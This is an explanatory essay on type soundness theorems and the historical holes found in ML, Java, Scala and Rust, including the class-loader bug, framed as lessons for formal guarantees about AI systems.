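# What the history of broken type soundness proofs teaches formal AI safety guarantees

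## What does a type soundness theorem promise?

A type is a label for a kind of data, such as numbers, text, or the truth values true and false. Many programming languages come with a type checker, a program that reads source code before it runs, works out a type for every expression, and rejects code that uses data of one type where an operation needs another. For example, it rejects code that adds a number to a truth value. If a type soundness theorem holds for a checker, then no program the checker accepts can, on any run, reach a state that is wrong under the language's definition.

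The type checker looks at one small piece of source code at a time, but the conclusion covers everything the program will ever do. *Counterexamples in Type Systems*, an online collection of programs that break such claims in real languages, defines a type system by this combination of local checks and a global property. A guarantee that an AI agent can never take certain actions has the same form, and programming language researchers have almost fifty years of experience with such guarantees, including some embarrassing failures.

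### Milner's "wrong"

Robin Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978) gave the field its slogan, that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Milner assigned a mathematical value to every expression of a small language. One of these values, "wrong", stands for a failure at run time, and it arises only when a conditional's condition is not a truth value or when a program tries to apply something that is not a function. He then defined when a value has a type, and under his definition "wrong" has none. He proved that every expression that obeys the typing rules has a value with a type, so that value cannot be "wrong".

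Milner needed a separate theorem about the checker, because an algorithm that decides whether a program obeys the typing rules could decide wrongly. He proved that every program his algorithm accepts does obey the rules.

His main proof also covered less than the language people were already using. By 1978 a checker of this design had been running for nearly two years in ML, the language Milner's group in Edinburgh used to control a theorem prover. ML had assignment, meaning commands that change a stored value, but the proof covered only a fragment without it. Milner acknowledged that a memory made the theorem harder to extend.

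### A language small enough to check by hand

The standard proof method is easiest to see on a toy language. The one below has numbers, truth values, addition and a conditional, and closely resembles the language in *Types*, a chapter of the textbook series Software Foundations.

```
expressions   e ::= n | true | false | e + e | if e then e else e
values        v ::= n | true | false
types         T ::= Num | Bool
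```

Four typing rules determine which expressions have a type. The checker accepts an expression if the rules give it one.

- T1: every number has type Num.
- T2: true and false have type Bool.
- T3: if e1 and e2 both have type Num, then e1 + e2 has type Num.
- T4: if e1 has type Bool, and e2 and e3 both have the same type T, then "if e1 then e2 else e3" has type T.

Six more rules determine how an expression runs, one small step at a time. The arrow means "becomes in one step".

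- E1: n1 + n2 → the number that is their sum.
- E2: if e1 → e1′, then e1 + e2 → e1′ + e2.
- E3: if e2 → e2′, then n1 + e2 → n1 + e2′.
- E4: if true then e2 else e3 → e2.
- E5: if false then e2 else e3 → e3.
- E6: if e1 → e1′, then "if e1 then e2 else e3" → "if e1′ then e2 else e3".

The expression (if true then 2 else 3) + 4 becomes 2 + 4 and then 6, which is a value, so the run ends. The expression 5 + true is not a value, since there is still an addition to do, but none of the six rules applies to it. Such an expression is stuck, and in this language, going wrong means getting stuck. The expression "if 42 then 0 else 1" is also stuck.

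### Progress and preservation

This formulation comes from *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994), which describes running a program as rewriting its text, as the rules above do, and so doesn't need Milner's special value. Its method also covers assignment, exceptions and other features that were hard to handle in earlier proofs. The two-theorem version now usually taught is a later simplification by Robert Harper, according to *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024).

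> Progress: if e has type T, then e is a value or there is some e′ with e → e′.
>
> Preservation: if e has type T and e → e′, then e′ has type T.

The proof of progress assumes the claim for the parts of an expression and derives it for the whole. Numbers and truth values are already values. Suppose e1 + e2 has type Num. Only T3 could have given it that type, so e1 and e2 also have type Num. By assumption, e1 either can take a step or is a value. If it can step, the whole sum can step by E2. If it is a value, it must be a number, because numbers are the only values of type Num (textbooks call this the canonical forms lemma). The same reasoning then applies to e2. If e2 can step, the sum can step by E3, and if e2 is a number, E1 adds the two numbers. For the conditional, T4 requires the condition e1 to have type Bool. If e1 can step, E6 applies. Otherwise e1 is true or false, and E4 or E5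 applies.

The proof of preservation checks each evaluation rule instead. E1 replaces a sum of type Num with a number, which also has type Num. In E2, the left part e1 has type Num, so e1′ has type Num by the assumption about smaller expressions, and the new sum has type Num by T3. E3 and E6 work the same way. E4 and E5 replace a conditional with one of its branches. T4 requires both branches to have type T, so the result has type T.

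If T4 is weakened to give every conditional the type of its first branch, whatever the second branch is, the checker accepts (if false then 1 else true) + 5. After one step this becomes true + 5, which is stuck. Progress still holds in the altered language, since every expression with a type is a value or can take a step, but preservation fails because the conditional has type Num and steps to true, which has type Bool. The program is a counterexample to soundness, and the flaw it demonstrates is called a soundness hole.

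The last part of the proof extends these results from single steps to whole runs. Suppose an accepted expression e0 has type T and runs e0 → e1 → … → en. By preservation, each expression in the run has the same type as the one before it, so en also has type T. By progress, en is then a value or can take another step, which means it is not stuck. This argument works for any n and any accepted program, so the conclusion covers infinitely many programs and runs of every length. In the machine-checked version in lecture slides on *Types*, this last part takes a handful of lines.

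No amount of testing could establish that every well-typed program is safe. A type soundness proof does so by going through each evaluation rule, so it covers only those rules. If a designer adds another rule, the old theorem remains true of the old language, but the new language has no soundness theorem until someone goes through the cases again.

Real languages need more machinery of the same sort. Timany and colleagues work with a language that has functions, shared memory and parallel threads, so the state of a run consists of the contents of memory and a list of threads rather than a single expression. They therefore extend typing from programs to whole machine states, using a table that records the type of every memory cell. Preservation then means that each step leaves the machine state well typed, though the table may grow. They call this extension typically straightforward, but it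 has to cover everything that can change during a run, because otherwise the proof is about a different machine.

### Who decides what counts as wrong

The toy language has no division, and *Type Safety*, a chapter of Harper's textbook, shows how adding it can break progress. The natural rule gives a quotient type Num whenever both parts have type Num, so 3 / 0 passes the checker even though it is not a value and has no next step. The designer can strengthen the type system so that the checker accepts a program only if it can prove that every divisor is nonzero, but Harper notes that this is hard to do without rejecting too many programs. The usual repair is to make division by zero an error with a defined outcome. Progress then means that an expression with a type is a value, can take a step, or has signalled an error, and preservation needs no change.

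The program 3 / 0 still fails to produce a number, and the theorem is true again because the designer added this failure to a list of permitted errors. *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of an online textbook from Brown University, points out that every soundness theorem has such a list. Programmers who rely on the theorem accept the list whether or not they have read it. The chapter admits that this looks like a cop-out, but argues that an error not on the list provably cannot happen. That defence seems right, so long as people read the list.

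Whether to rule out endless loops is another such choice. In Milner's system, a computation that never finishes has every type, so it never counts as wrong. Java's type system doesn't guarantee that programs halt either. The type system of Rocq, formerly called Coq, does. *Counterexamples in Type Systems* observes that an endless loop that is an ordinary program in Java would therefore be a counterexample in Rocq.

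A theorem can also be true while something plainly bad happens. Timany and colleagues make the point with an operation that they call "gremlin". When a program runs it, gremlin either does nothing or picks some memory cell that holds a whole number and sets it to 0. Both progress and preservation survive, because gremlin can always act and it replaces a number by a number. Yet no programmer could work with it. A module that keeps a private counter, and relies on the counter never going down, can find it back at 0 at any moment. Gremlin sounds contrived, but before version 9 Java's reflection feature let any code change the private data of any object, with much the same effect and no violation of type soundness. (Code that a programmer explicitly marks as unsafe falls outside the classical theorem altogether.)

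### Sound and incomplete

Soundness means that if the checker accepts a program, the program never goes wrong. The converse, that the checker accepts every program that never goes wrong, is called completeness, and practical type systems lack it. The toy checker rejects (if true then 1 else false) + 2 because the branches differ in type, even though the program always evaluates to 3. Milner gave a more useful example, a function that takes another function and applies it to two things. Calling it with list reversal and two lists of different types would work, but his system rejects the program.

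For the toy language, a complete checker is possible because every program finishes and the checker could run it. If the language has loops, a program may never finish, so this method no longer works. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C and then adds 5 to true. This program goes wrong if and only if C finishes. A sound and complete checker would therefore decide, for every C, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

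Designers who want soundness must therefore accept that the checker will reject some safe programs. The theorem doesn't limit how many, so even a checker that rejects every program is sound.

### Errors that stop a program and errors that do not

A stuck expression has no next step in the formal semantics, but a real processor keeps executing. Milner listed efficiency among the attractions of his scheme, because once the checker has accepted a program, the compiler can produce code that carries no type labels on data and doesn't check at run time whether the values being added are numbers. If the soundness theorem is false, that code adds the bits it is given, whether or not they represent numbers. Milner's example came from Lisp, which has no such checker. A Lisp programmer who asks for the tail of something that is not a list can end up "absurdly adding a property list to an integer".

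Trapped errors stop a program at once, while untrapped errors let it carry on with bad data. *The Guarantees Your Type System Makes*, an essay from April 2026, divides 10 by 0 in Rust and C. The Rust program stops with a message that names the problem, because a run-time check replaces a static one. In C, with optimisation on, GCC compiled the whole program to an illegal instruction, which made it crash, and Clang deleted the division, so the program printed 151705912. A third compiler, Fil-C, produced a program that printed 0. All three results comply with the C standard, which leaves division by zero undefined and so requires no particular behaviour.

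The Rust crash is the best of these outcomes, because somebody notices it. People who study soundness holes care so much about small ones because even a small hole can let a program treat a number as a memory address and then read or overwrite anything in its memory, which is far worse than stopping.

### The same promise in a proof assistant

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs people or AI systems write in it. Most of its code helps users find and assemble proofs, and a mistake there does little harm because a small component, the kernel, does the final check on every proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

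Lean's kernel is itself a type checker. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, describes it as a checker for a typed calculus. A statement is a type, a proof of the statement is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking the program's type. The statement False is a type that should have no programs. Soundness of the kernel means that it never accepts a proof of False, which is essential because every other statement follows from such a proof. This is also why Rocq cannot allow endless loops the way Java does. Milner's endless computation had every type, so in a proof assistant it would also have type False and be a proof of a contradiction.

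Milner's group built ML for the theorem prover Edinburgh LCF. As Lawrence Paulson recounts in *50 years of proof assistants*, LCF had a type of theorems whose values only the rules of inference could produce. ML's type checker prevented anyone from forging a theorem, so a soundness hole in ML would have made the prover unsound too.

A kernel checks a proof against a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone defines multiplication wrongly, Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong operation. The most careful procedure in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, reserved for high-risk cases such as proofs from unaligned AI, uses a sandbox and more than one independent checker. Even then, users have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and the connecting software work, that no single bug affects all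 the checkers at once, and that no human made a mistake in the statement. The risk of bugs is real. A Lean release in July 2026 fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of False accepted, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

### Five parts of a "never"

Any guarantee that a system will never do something has five parts, and the two examples so far show what they look like.

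| Part | Toy language | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | Expressions and rules E1 to E6 | Lean's logic, written as a typed calculus |
| Forbidden outcomes | A stuck expression | An accepted proof of False |
| Check | A type checker for T1 to T4 | The kernel |
| Proof that the check suffices | Progress, preservation, induction over steps | An argument that the logic is consistent and that the kernel follows it |
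| Trusted base | The checker's code, the compiler, the hardware | The kernel's code, the compiler, the hardware, the human reading of the statement |

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. It can be shrunk by proving parts of it correct. For example, the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's, has a certified counterpart called Candle. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) reported that, after thirty years of trying, nobody had yet done the same for dependent type theory, the family of logics that includes Lean's and Rocq's. The trusted base can also be larger than it looks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its data), includes the theorem statement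 in the trusted base, because a proof of a misstated theorem can pass the kernel without establishing the intended property. The survey also notes that correctness proofs for OpenVM, a system built from separate components called chips, assume the soundness of the argument that ties the chips together.

Any of the five can fail while the others are in order. Milner's proof was fine for its model, but the model had no assignment. In the gremlin example, the forbidden outcomes do not include a corrupted counter. Different faults can also produce the same symptom, which makes the faulty part harder to find. Suppose (if false then 1 else true) + 5 gets past a type checker and the run ends stuck at true + 5. Perhaps the designer wrote T4 badly, in which case any soundness proof for the language contains an error. Or T4 may be right on paper and the theorem true, but the programmer who wrote the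 checker forgot to compare the types of the two branches. A line of code would fix the checker, but correcting T4 means changing the language.

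## How can features that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Polymorphism, the subject of Milner's theorem, lets one function work on data of many types. Polymorphism and assignment are each safe in a language that lacks the other, but a language that combines them in the obvious way lets a program add 1 to true. This kind of failure is called a feature interaction. ML, Java, Scala and Rust have all had soundness holes of this kind, and Rust still has one that dates from 2015.

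### One cell, two types

The function `fn x => x` returns its argument. It has type α → α for every type α, so a program may apply it to both a number and a truth value. ML allows this for names bound with "let". In `let val x = e1 in e2 end`, the checker works out a type for e1. If that type contains a variable such as α that nothing else constrains, the checker generalises it, so each use of x in e2 can have a different type for α.

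*Simple Imperative Polymorphism* (Wright, 1995) explains why this is safe in a language without assignment. There, replacing every x in a let-expression with a copy of e1 doesn't change the result. Each copy could have its own type, and generalising lets each use of x have its own type without the copying.

Memory cells break the equivalence. In ML, `ref 1` creates a cell containing 1, `:=` changes the contents of a cell and `!` reads them. The expression `let val x = ref 1 in x := 2; !x end` returns 2, because both uses of x refer to one cell. Its expansion replaces each use of x with `ref 1`, so it changes one cell, reads another and returns 1. A checker that ignores this difference accepts the following program.

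```
let val r = ref (fn x => x)     (* r: a cell for α → α, for every α *)
in  r := (fn n => n + 1);       (* this use chooses α = int *)
    (!r) true                   (* this use chooses α = bool *)
end
```

Each line type-checks by itself. When the program runs, the second line stores a function on integers in the only cell, and the third line applies that function to true, so the program gets stuck at true + 1.

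Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, credit the discovery of this hole to Gordon, Milner and Wadsworth, who described it in the 1979 book that first presented ML in full. Nobody needed a crash to find it, and their language guarded against it with a rule that if a function assigns to a variable from an enclosing scope, that variable's type may not contain type variables. The rule was right, but they had no proof of it until Volpano and Smith supplied one in 1995, in *A Type Soundness Proof for Variables in LCF ML*.

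### What the repairs cost programmers

The old rule dealt with variables whose addresses a program could not pass around. In Standard ML, the later version of the language, cells are ordinary values that a function can return or store in other cells, so the designers needed a more general rule. According to Wright, no algorithm can work out exactly which type variables are safe to generalise, so every repair is an approximation. The table shows the type that each of four repairs gives to a sorting function that takes an ordering and a list and uses a temporary cell internally.

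| Repair | What the checker tracks | Type of the sorting function |
|---|---|---|
| Damas (1985) | The types of cells that a function may create | (α → α → bool) → α list → α list, with the set {α} attached to the main arrow |
| Tofte (1990) | Which type variables may describe the contents of a cell | The same, with α marked "imperative" |
| MacQueen's weak types | How many arguments a function takes before it creates a cell | The same, with α marked 2 |
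| Wright (1995) | Nothing | (α → α → bool) → α list → α list |

Standard ML adopted Tofte's repair, in which storing a value in a cell marks every type variable in the value's type as imperative. A let-expression generalises a marked variable only if the form of e1 guarantees that evaluating it creates no cell. The compiler Standard ML of New Jersey used MacQueen's refinement, which uses numbers as marks, for several years. A sorting function marked 2 creates no cell until it has both of its arguments, so a programmer can supply just the ordering and still get a polymorphic function.

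These systems accept every cell-free program that Milner's checker accepted, but a function's type now depends on how the function is written. This was a nuisance in ML, where a module's interface is separate from its implementation. Suppose an interface lists a sorting function with the plain type in the last row. If a programmer speeds up the function with a temporary array, it no longer fits the interface. The programmer must then change the interface, even though the function still does the same job.

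Wright chose instead to reject some harmless programs. Under his value restriction, a let-expression generalises only if e1 is a syntactic value, which means a constant, a variable, a function expression, or a data constructor applied to values. Evaluating such an expression has no effects, so it doesn't matter whether it happens once or many times. `ref (fn x => x)` is not a syntactic value, so r in the counterexample must have a single type. The program uses the function stored in r as both int → int and bool → bool, so the checker rejects it.

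If `id` names the function `fn x => x`, the rule also rejects `let val g = id id in (g 7, g false) end`, which is harmless because `id id` just returns `id`. The programmer can usually get such code accepted by wrapping the computation in a function, as in `fn z => id id z`, but the program then repeats the computation at every call. Wrapping does not work if the computation sets up a counter of how often the program calls `g`, because the wrapped version sets up a new counter each time. It also does not work if the computation produces a polymorphic list, because only a computation that produces a function can be wrapped this way.

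To find out how much the new rule would affect existing programs, Wright modified the New Jersey compiler and ran it on 19 of them, totaling more than 250,000 lines. Eight needed no changes. The theorem prover HOL90, with 83,100 lines, needed four wrappings, and Isabelle, with 18,600 lines, needed two. None of the changes measurably affected speed. I see no reason to discount this result, because the programmers had been free to write the expressions the rule forbids but rarely had.

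### Continuations, and a claim that went too far

The value restriction also closes a hole that involves continuations rather than memory cells. A continuation is the rest of a computation, packaged as a value that a program can store and use. `callcc` captures the current continuation, and `throw` abandons the current computation and passes a value to a captured continuation. For example, a function that multiplies the numbers in a list can capture its continuation at the start and, if it finds a zero, use `throw` to return 0 immediately.

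In January 1991, Duba, Harper and MacQueen, in *Typing First-Class Continuations in ML*, proposed types for these operations and proved a soundness theorem for a small fragment of ML. They left out polymorphism on the grounds that "the main issues do not involve polymorphism". They did find a problem in interactive sessions, where a user could capture the continuation of a line that defines an integer and then throw 3 to it from a line that defines a truth value. The New Jersey compiler already prevented this by making continuations expire. Their conclusion went further than the theorem, since they wrote that they were pleasantly surprised that continuations fitted into a polymorphic language like ML with just one new type and a couple of operations.

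On 8 July 1991, Harper and Lillibridge (1991), in *ML with callcc is unsound*, sent the Standard ML mailing list a program that the New Jersey compiler accepted and that then made it "fail in unpleasant ways". The journal version of the conference paper, Harper, Duba and MacQueen (1993), in *Typing first-class continuations in ML*, has a shorter counterexample. In ML notation it looks like this:

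```
let val f = callcc (fn k => fn x => throw k (fn y => x))
in  f 1;                        (* jumps back and redefines f *)
    f true                      (* has type bool, returns 1 *)
end
```

At first, f is a function that takes x, jumps back to the point where the program was defining f, and redefines f as the function that always returns x. The call `f 1` therefore restarts the body with an f that always returns 1. This time `f 1` returns 1, and so does `f true`. But the checker gave f the type α → α for every α, so `f true` should return a truth value.

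The theorem of January 1991 still held because it did not cover polymorphism, as Harper and Lillibridge pointed out in their message. They refuted Felleisen and Wright's claim that the polymorphic system was sound. As Harper understood it, Felleisen and Wright had already repaired their proof by restricting the language. Felleisen and Wright's method became the standard one, and the abstract of their 1994 paper describes its theorem as the first soundness proof for polymorphic exceptions and continuations.

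Harper and Lillibridge found the counterexample while trying to extend the conference paper's proof technique to polymorphism. The journal version shows that the extended proof, which checks each evaluation rule, fails only in the case for `callcc`. That case requires the captured continuation to accept any value of one particular type. But a continuation that finishes a let-expression may use its value at many types, so it requires a polymorphic value, and ML's continuation types cannot express that requirement. In the program above, the jump passes a function of type int → int to a let-expression that then applies it to true.

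Harper and colleagues proved three repairs sound. Two of them change let-expressions for every program, either by evaluating e1 again at each use or by requiring it to be a value. The third puts Tofte's imperative marks on the type of `callcc`, which affects only programs that use continuations but rejects some safe ones. Harper and Lillibridge had already called a similar repair unsatisfactory. Continuations have nothing to do with memory cells, so they thought the trouble suggested a more general problem with ML's types. Wright's rule supports their view, because the original type of `callcc` is sound once only values are polymorphic. John Reppy's Concurrent ML library had been using that type all along, with a separate proof by hand that the library was safe.

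### Null and the impossible type

Java added generics in 2004, the year Scala was first released publicly. Generics are Java's form of polymorphism. For example, `List<String>` is a list of strings. A class can also restrict its type parameters, so `B extends A` requires B to be a subtype of A. A wildcard such as `? super T` stands for some unknown type that has T as a subtype. Amin and Tate combined these features in a short program. The version below follows theirs but uses different names.

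```
class Below<A, B extends A> {}            // B must be a subtype of A

class Lifter<A> {
  <B extends A> A lift(Below<A,B> proof, B b) { return b; }
}

class Demo {
  static <T,U> U coerce(T t) {
    Below<U, ? super T> proof = null;     // no real object fits here
    Lifter<U> lifter = new Lifter<U>();
    return lifter.lift(proof, t);
  }
  public static void main(String[] args) {
    String s = Demo.<Integer,String>coerce(0);
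  }
}
```

The method `coerce` turns a value of any type T into a value of any type U without a cast. To check the call to `lift`, the compiler names the unknown type behind the wildcard, say Z. The wildcard requires T to be a subtype of Z. `Below` requires its second parameter to be a subtype of its first, so the compiler also assumes that Z is a subtype of U. The call needs a type B that equals Z, is a supertype of T and is a subtype of U. Z meets all three conditions under these assumptions, so the compiler accepts the call.

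With Integer for T and String for U, there is no such Z. A program can therefore never construct an object of type `Below<String, ? super Integer>`, and if objects were the only values, no program could reach the dangerous call. But in Java `null` belongs to every class type, including this one. The compiler takes a value of this type as evidence that the constraints hold, but `null` has the type whether or not they hold. The problem can arise even in a program that never writes `null`, because Java sets every field of a class type to null before the constructor fills it in. Amin and Tate give a version that reads such a field before it is filled in.

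The Scala program works the same way but uses a different feature. A Scala value can have a type as a member, with limits on what that type may be. The program declares a value whose type member must be a supertype of Integer and a subtype of String, and sets that value to null.

Both programs compile, but neither corrupts memory. Java compilers produce code for the Java Virtual Machine (JVM), and Java's designers had kept generics out of the JVM. The compiler therefore erases type parameters and inserts run-time casts where a generic result goes into a variable of a specific type. When `main` tries to store the result in `s`, the cast fails and the program stops with an error message. The JVM's safety did not depend on generics. If the JVM had relied on the source types, it could have read a field that the object does not have.

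The programs would have worked in 2004, and Amin and Tate published them in 2016. Geoffrey Washburn had reported the Scala hole in December 2008, under the title "Another type soundness hole", but the Scala developers deferred it and nobody saw its wider significance. (Automated searches have since found the Scala hole again.)

Researchers had formalised parts of Java many times in those twelve years, and had proved many of their models sound. The trouble goes back to Featherweight Java, a deliberately tiny model from 2001 that leaves out null. That omission was harmless, because Featherweight Java and its extension with generics both remain sound when null is added. Wild FJ and TameFJ then added wildcards. Their designers concentrated on the new feature and did not restore null, which their predecessors had considered uninteresting. According to Amin and Tate, an earlier model called ClassicJava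 could have revealed the problem, but using it would have meant more work with no obvious benefit at the time. Machine-checking the proofs would not have helped, because a proof assistant would have confirmed the theorem about the language without null.

Amin and Tate found the hole by looking for a step in a soundness proof for Scala's core that would fail if null were a value. For Java, they proposed that the compiler reject a call or insert a null check whenever a wildcard supplies a subtype relation that would not otherwise hold. A simpler option is to ban `? super` on parameters that have their own constraint, a combination that hardly ever occurs in real code. In 2016 the Java team planned to adopt one of Amin and Tate's proposals. The Scala team had meanwhile found related holes that do not depend on null, saw no principled way to repair them all, and decided to rely on the JVM's casts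 for the time being.

### Rust and the condition that disappears

Rust has no garbage collector, so its type checker uses lifetimes to ensure that no reference outlives the data it points to. The type `&'a T` is a reference to a `T` that is valid for the lifetime `'a`, and the lifetime `'static` lasts for the program's whole run. Rust is meant to guarantee that code outside blocks marked "unsafe" can never use a reference to freed memory. Issue 25860, which dates from 28 May 2015, describes a way to break that guarantee.

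Two features cause it: implied bounds and variance. A reference that is valid for `'a` and points to another reference that is valid for `'b` makes sense only if `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`. This is an implied bound, so a function that takes an argument of type `&'a &'b ()`, where `()` is a type that holds no data, can rely on the condition without declaring it. Variance is the set of rules for replacing one lifetime in a type with another. A long-lived reference can stand in for a short-lived one. The direction is reversed for function arguments, because a function that can handle short-lived references can also handle long-lived ones.

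```
static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();

// The first argument's type implies that 'b lasts at least as long as 'a.
fn shrink<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T, _: &()) -> &'a T { v }

// Turns a reference with any lifetime 's into one that never expires.
fn stretch<'s, T>(x: &'s T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'s T, &()) -> &'static T = shrink;
    f(UNIT, x, &())
}
```

The function `shrink` is harmless, since the reference it returns has a lifetime no longer than that of the reference it received. `stretch` uses `shrink` with `'static` for `'a` and `'s` for `'b`. The first argument should then have type `&'static &'s ()`, which is valid only if `'s` lasts for the program's whole run. But variance allows the compiler to replace this type with `&'static &'static ()`, which is always valid. The replacement removes the condition on `'s`, and the constant `UNIT` has the new type,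 so the compiler accepts it as the argument. A caller can then free the data behind `x` and keep using the result.

As in Java, the checker treats the existence of a value as evidence that a condition holds, even though the function never reads the value. Amin and Tate had warned in 2016 that any language whose types provide evidence in this way is open to the same problem. Rust has no null, but variance provides the false evidence instead.

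A library called cve-rs deliberately uses the hole to produce memory errors without any unsafe code. Triggering it by accident seems very unlikely. In *Soundness Concern*, a thread on the Rust users' forum, a programmer asks whether the issue is a reason to choose C++ instead, and others reply that nobody has recorded an accidental case. One of them adds that safe Rust is meant to catch the mistakes of trusted programmers and was never a sandbox for hostile code, since a safe program can launch any other program on the machine. That is a fair defence of Rust for ordinary use, but it doesn't help anyone who runs code from an author who may be looking for holes.

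### Why the Rust hole is still open

The developers added a check that rejected the original program, but programmers got around it by leaving out one type annotation. A later fix rejected that version too, and one of the Rust Project's compiler tests records the error message. The third argument of `shrink` looks pointless, but it gets around the later fix. Each call can choose that argument's lifetime separately, so the type of `f` begins, in effect, with "for every lifetime", which Rust programmers write as `for<'a>` and call a binder.

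The compiler normally ensures that implied conditions hold by checking that every type a program uses makes sense. According to *Implied bounds*, in the rustc-dev-guide for compiler developers, the compiler skips constraints that involve lifetimes from a binder, because a binder carries no record of the conditions on them. If the compiler enforced those constraints without such a record, it would reject correct functions whose arguments satisfy the conditions. Removing implied bounds would also close the hole, but programmers would then have to write out conditions they can now omit. *Project Zero*, the Rust Project's plan to fix every known hole in the type system, says such bugs generally stay open because naive fixes also break safe code.

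The proper fix is to let a function type keep its conditions. The type of `shrink` would then include the condition that `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`, and keep it when variance changes the type of the first argument. Choosing `'static` for `'a` later would require `'s` to last for the whole run, so the compiler would reject `stretch`. The idea is simple, but it affects how the compiler represents and compares lifetimes everywhere.

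It also depends on a new trait solver. A trait is a set of functions that different types can implement, and the solver works out which implementation applies (Alden, 2026, *Rust's next-generation trait solver*). *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) announced on 21 August 2026 that the new solver would be on by default in nightly builds, the daily test versions of the compiler. lcnr calls this the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release and counts more than 200 issues that it fixes. The change does not itself fix issue 25860, but removing the old solver will make it possible to fix the remaining holes.

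Stable Rust does not yet fully use the new solver. In September, Hexcat, a company whose engineers do much of this work, reported a proposal in its *Monthly updates* (2026) to include the solver in Rust 1.101. *Rust Versions* from releases.rs lists that version for 24 December 2026. Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026), dated 12 November, does not list the solver among its features.

Even after the new solver reaches stable Rust, the repair will still be missing, and programmers can expect the hole to remain for some time. The Rust Project's *Next-Gen Region Constraints* describes the work on lifetimes needed to fix 25860 and six other soundness bugs. The first step of that work will record conditions for only a few kinds of binder. According to older design notes in the Rust Project's *Assumptions on Binders Project Group*, a first version without the check on binders would fix none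 of the soundness bugs, but the check should close 25860. Project Zero schedules it for "Future", while most of its other items are dated 2026.

### Adding a feature to an old proof

A new feature adds cases to a soundness proof and can also require changes to the old ones. Null adds a value to every class type, so any old case that infers "this value is an object of class C" from "this value has type C" has to be rechecked. With continuations, only the new case fails, but it fails because of what let-expressions do. Someone who adds a feature therefore has to recheck the whole proof, including the parts that seem unrelated to it.

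Testing features in pairs is not enough either. A reply in *Soundness Concern* attributes the Rust hole to a combination of four features: references to references, implied bounds, conversions between function types, and reversed variance for arguments. A language with 20 features has 190 pairs but 4,845 groups of four, and real languages have far more than 20 features.

Amin and Tate suggest ways to make old proofs safer to build on, while admitting that they have the benefit of hindsight. A paper presenting a small model could list the missing features most likely to break it, as experimental papers list threats to validity. More ambitiously, it could prove soundness for an open-ended language, allowing for unknown extra features and stating what each must satisfy. For example, an expression of class type C must either keep running or produce a proper object of class C. Numbers would meet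 this condition automatically, because a number never has a class type. Null would fail it, so whoever added wildcards later would have known to worry about null.

Wright's repair avoids the problem. His checker is equivalent to Tofte's with every type variable marked imperative, so the existing soundness proofs for Tofte's system cover it. In general, a change that only makes a checker stricter, without changing how programs behave, cannot make a sound system unsound, but a designer who adds a feature cannot rely on this argument.

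Rust's developers have documented one unsafe interaction before adding the feature that could cause it. *RFC 2089* proposes extending Rust's implied bounds from lifetimes to conditions on traits. The Rust Project keeps a test program that uses this extension to recreate issue 25860. The compiler rejects the program today because the feature does not exist. A comment in the file warns that part of the program will compile once somebody adds the feature, and that a careless implementation would be unsound.

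## Can a sound language be broken from outside its model?

The holes in the last section were in the languages, so a proof that covered every feature would have exposed them. But a running program also depends on things that have no typing rule, such as the machinery that loads its code, the internal code of its libraries, and the memory chips. An unmodelled extension is anything the real system can do or depends on that the proof's model leaves out. Even if the theorem is true of the model, an accepted program can still go wrong on the real machine.

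### One name, two classes

A Java program loads its classes while it runs. An object called a class loader finds the code for a name such as `R` and passes it to the JVM, and programmers can write their own loaders. Sun, the company behind Java, introduced loaders for its HotJava browser, which gave applets (small programs from web pages) separate loaders, so two applets could each have a class named `R` without interfering. The JVM therefore identifies a class by its name and the loader that defined it, but the Java language uses the name alone, and the compiler checks types that way.

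Saraswat (1997), in *Java is not type-safe*, used this gap to read and change private data. In outline, his program looks like this:

```
// the system loader supplies these
public class R  { private int r = 1; }
public class RR { public R getR() { return new R(); } }

// the program's own loader supplies these
public class R  { public int r; }
public class RT { /* ... */ R x = new RR().getR();  x.r = 300960; /* ... */ }
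```

The program's loader forwards requests for `RR` to the system loader but supplies its own `R`. When `RT` calls `getR`, it receives an instance of the system loader's `R` and treats it as an instance of the program's `R`, in which `r` is public. On Sun's JDK 1.1.3, the program printed the private value, 1, and then changed it. Saraswat next put two extra fields before `r` in the program's `R`. The JVM then read past the end of the actual object and printed 6946913, the value that happened to be there. When he called a method that the system loader's `R` lacked, the JVM crashed.

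The JVM compared only names when it connected the call in `RT` to the method in `RR`. A proof about Java source code could not have revealed this problem, because in source code a class name has only one meaning. Drossopoulou and Eisenbach presented their work on Java's soundness, *Java is Type Safe – Probably*, at a conference in June 1997, a month before Saraswat first circulated his note.

Liang and Bracha (1998), in *Dynamic Class Loading in the Java Virtual Machine*, saw no immediate security risk because browsers did not let untrusted applets create class loaders. That restriction mattered because, according to *Securing Java*, a team at Princeton had found that a hostile loader could use this kind of confusion to break into the system.

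Liang and Bracha, who worked at Sun, also described the repair. The new JVM records constraints between loaders. When `RT` refers to `getR`, the JVM records that `R` must mean the same class to both loaders. If the loaders have already defined different classes, the reference fails at once. Otherwise, the JVM stops with an error when the second loader tries to define a different `R`. Comparing names and loaders together would be simpler, but the JVM would then have to load classes before the program needed them, and Java loads classes as late as possible. The constraints are checked when the JVM links classes together, so method calls need no extra checks.

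Sun shipped the repair in JDK 1.2. While writing formal specifications for parts of the JVM, Coglio and Goldberg (2001, *Type safety in the JVM*) found more type-safety bugs in that release, which again involved spoofing class names through loaders that forward requests. In a mailing-list message, Saraswat (2002) blamed the original bug on naive reasoning by the designers. Yet he had pointed out in his own earlier note that the JVM specification contained the right rule, and that neither the compiler nor the JVM followed it throughout.

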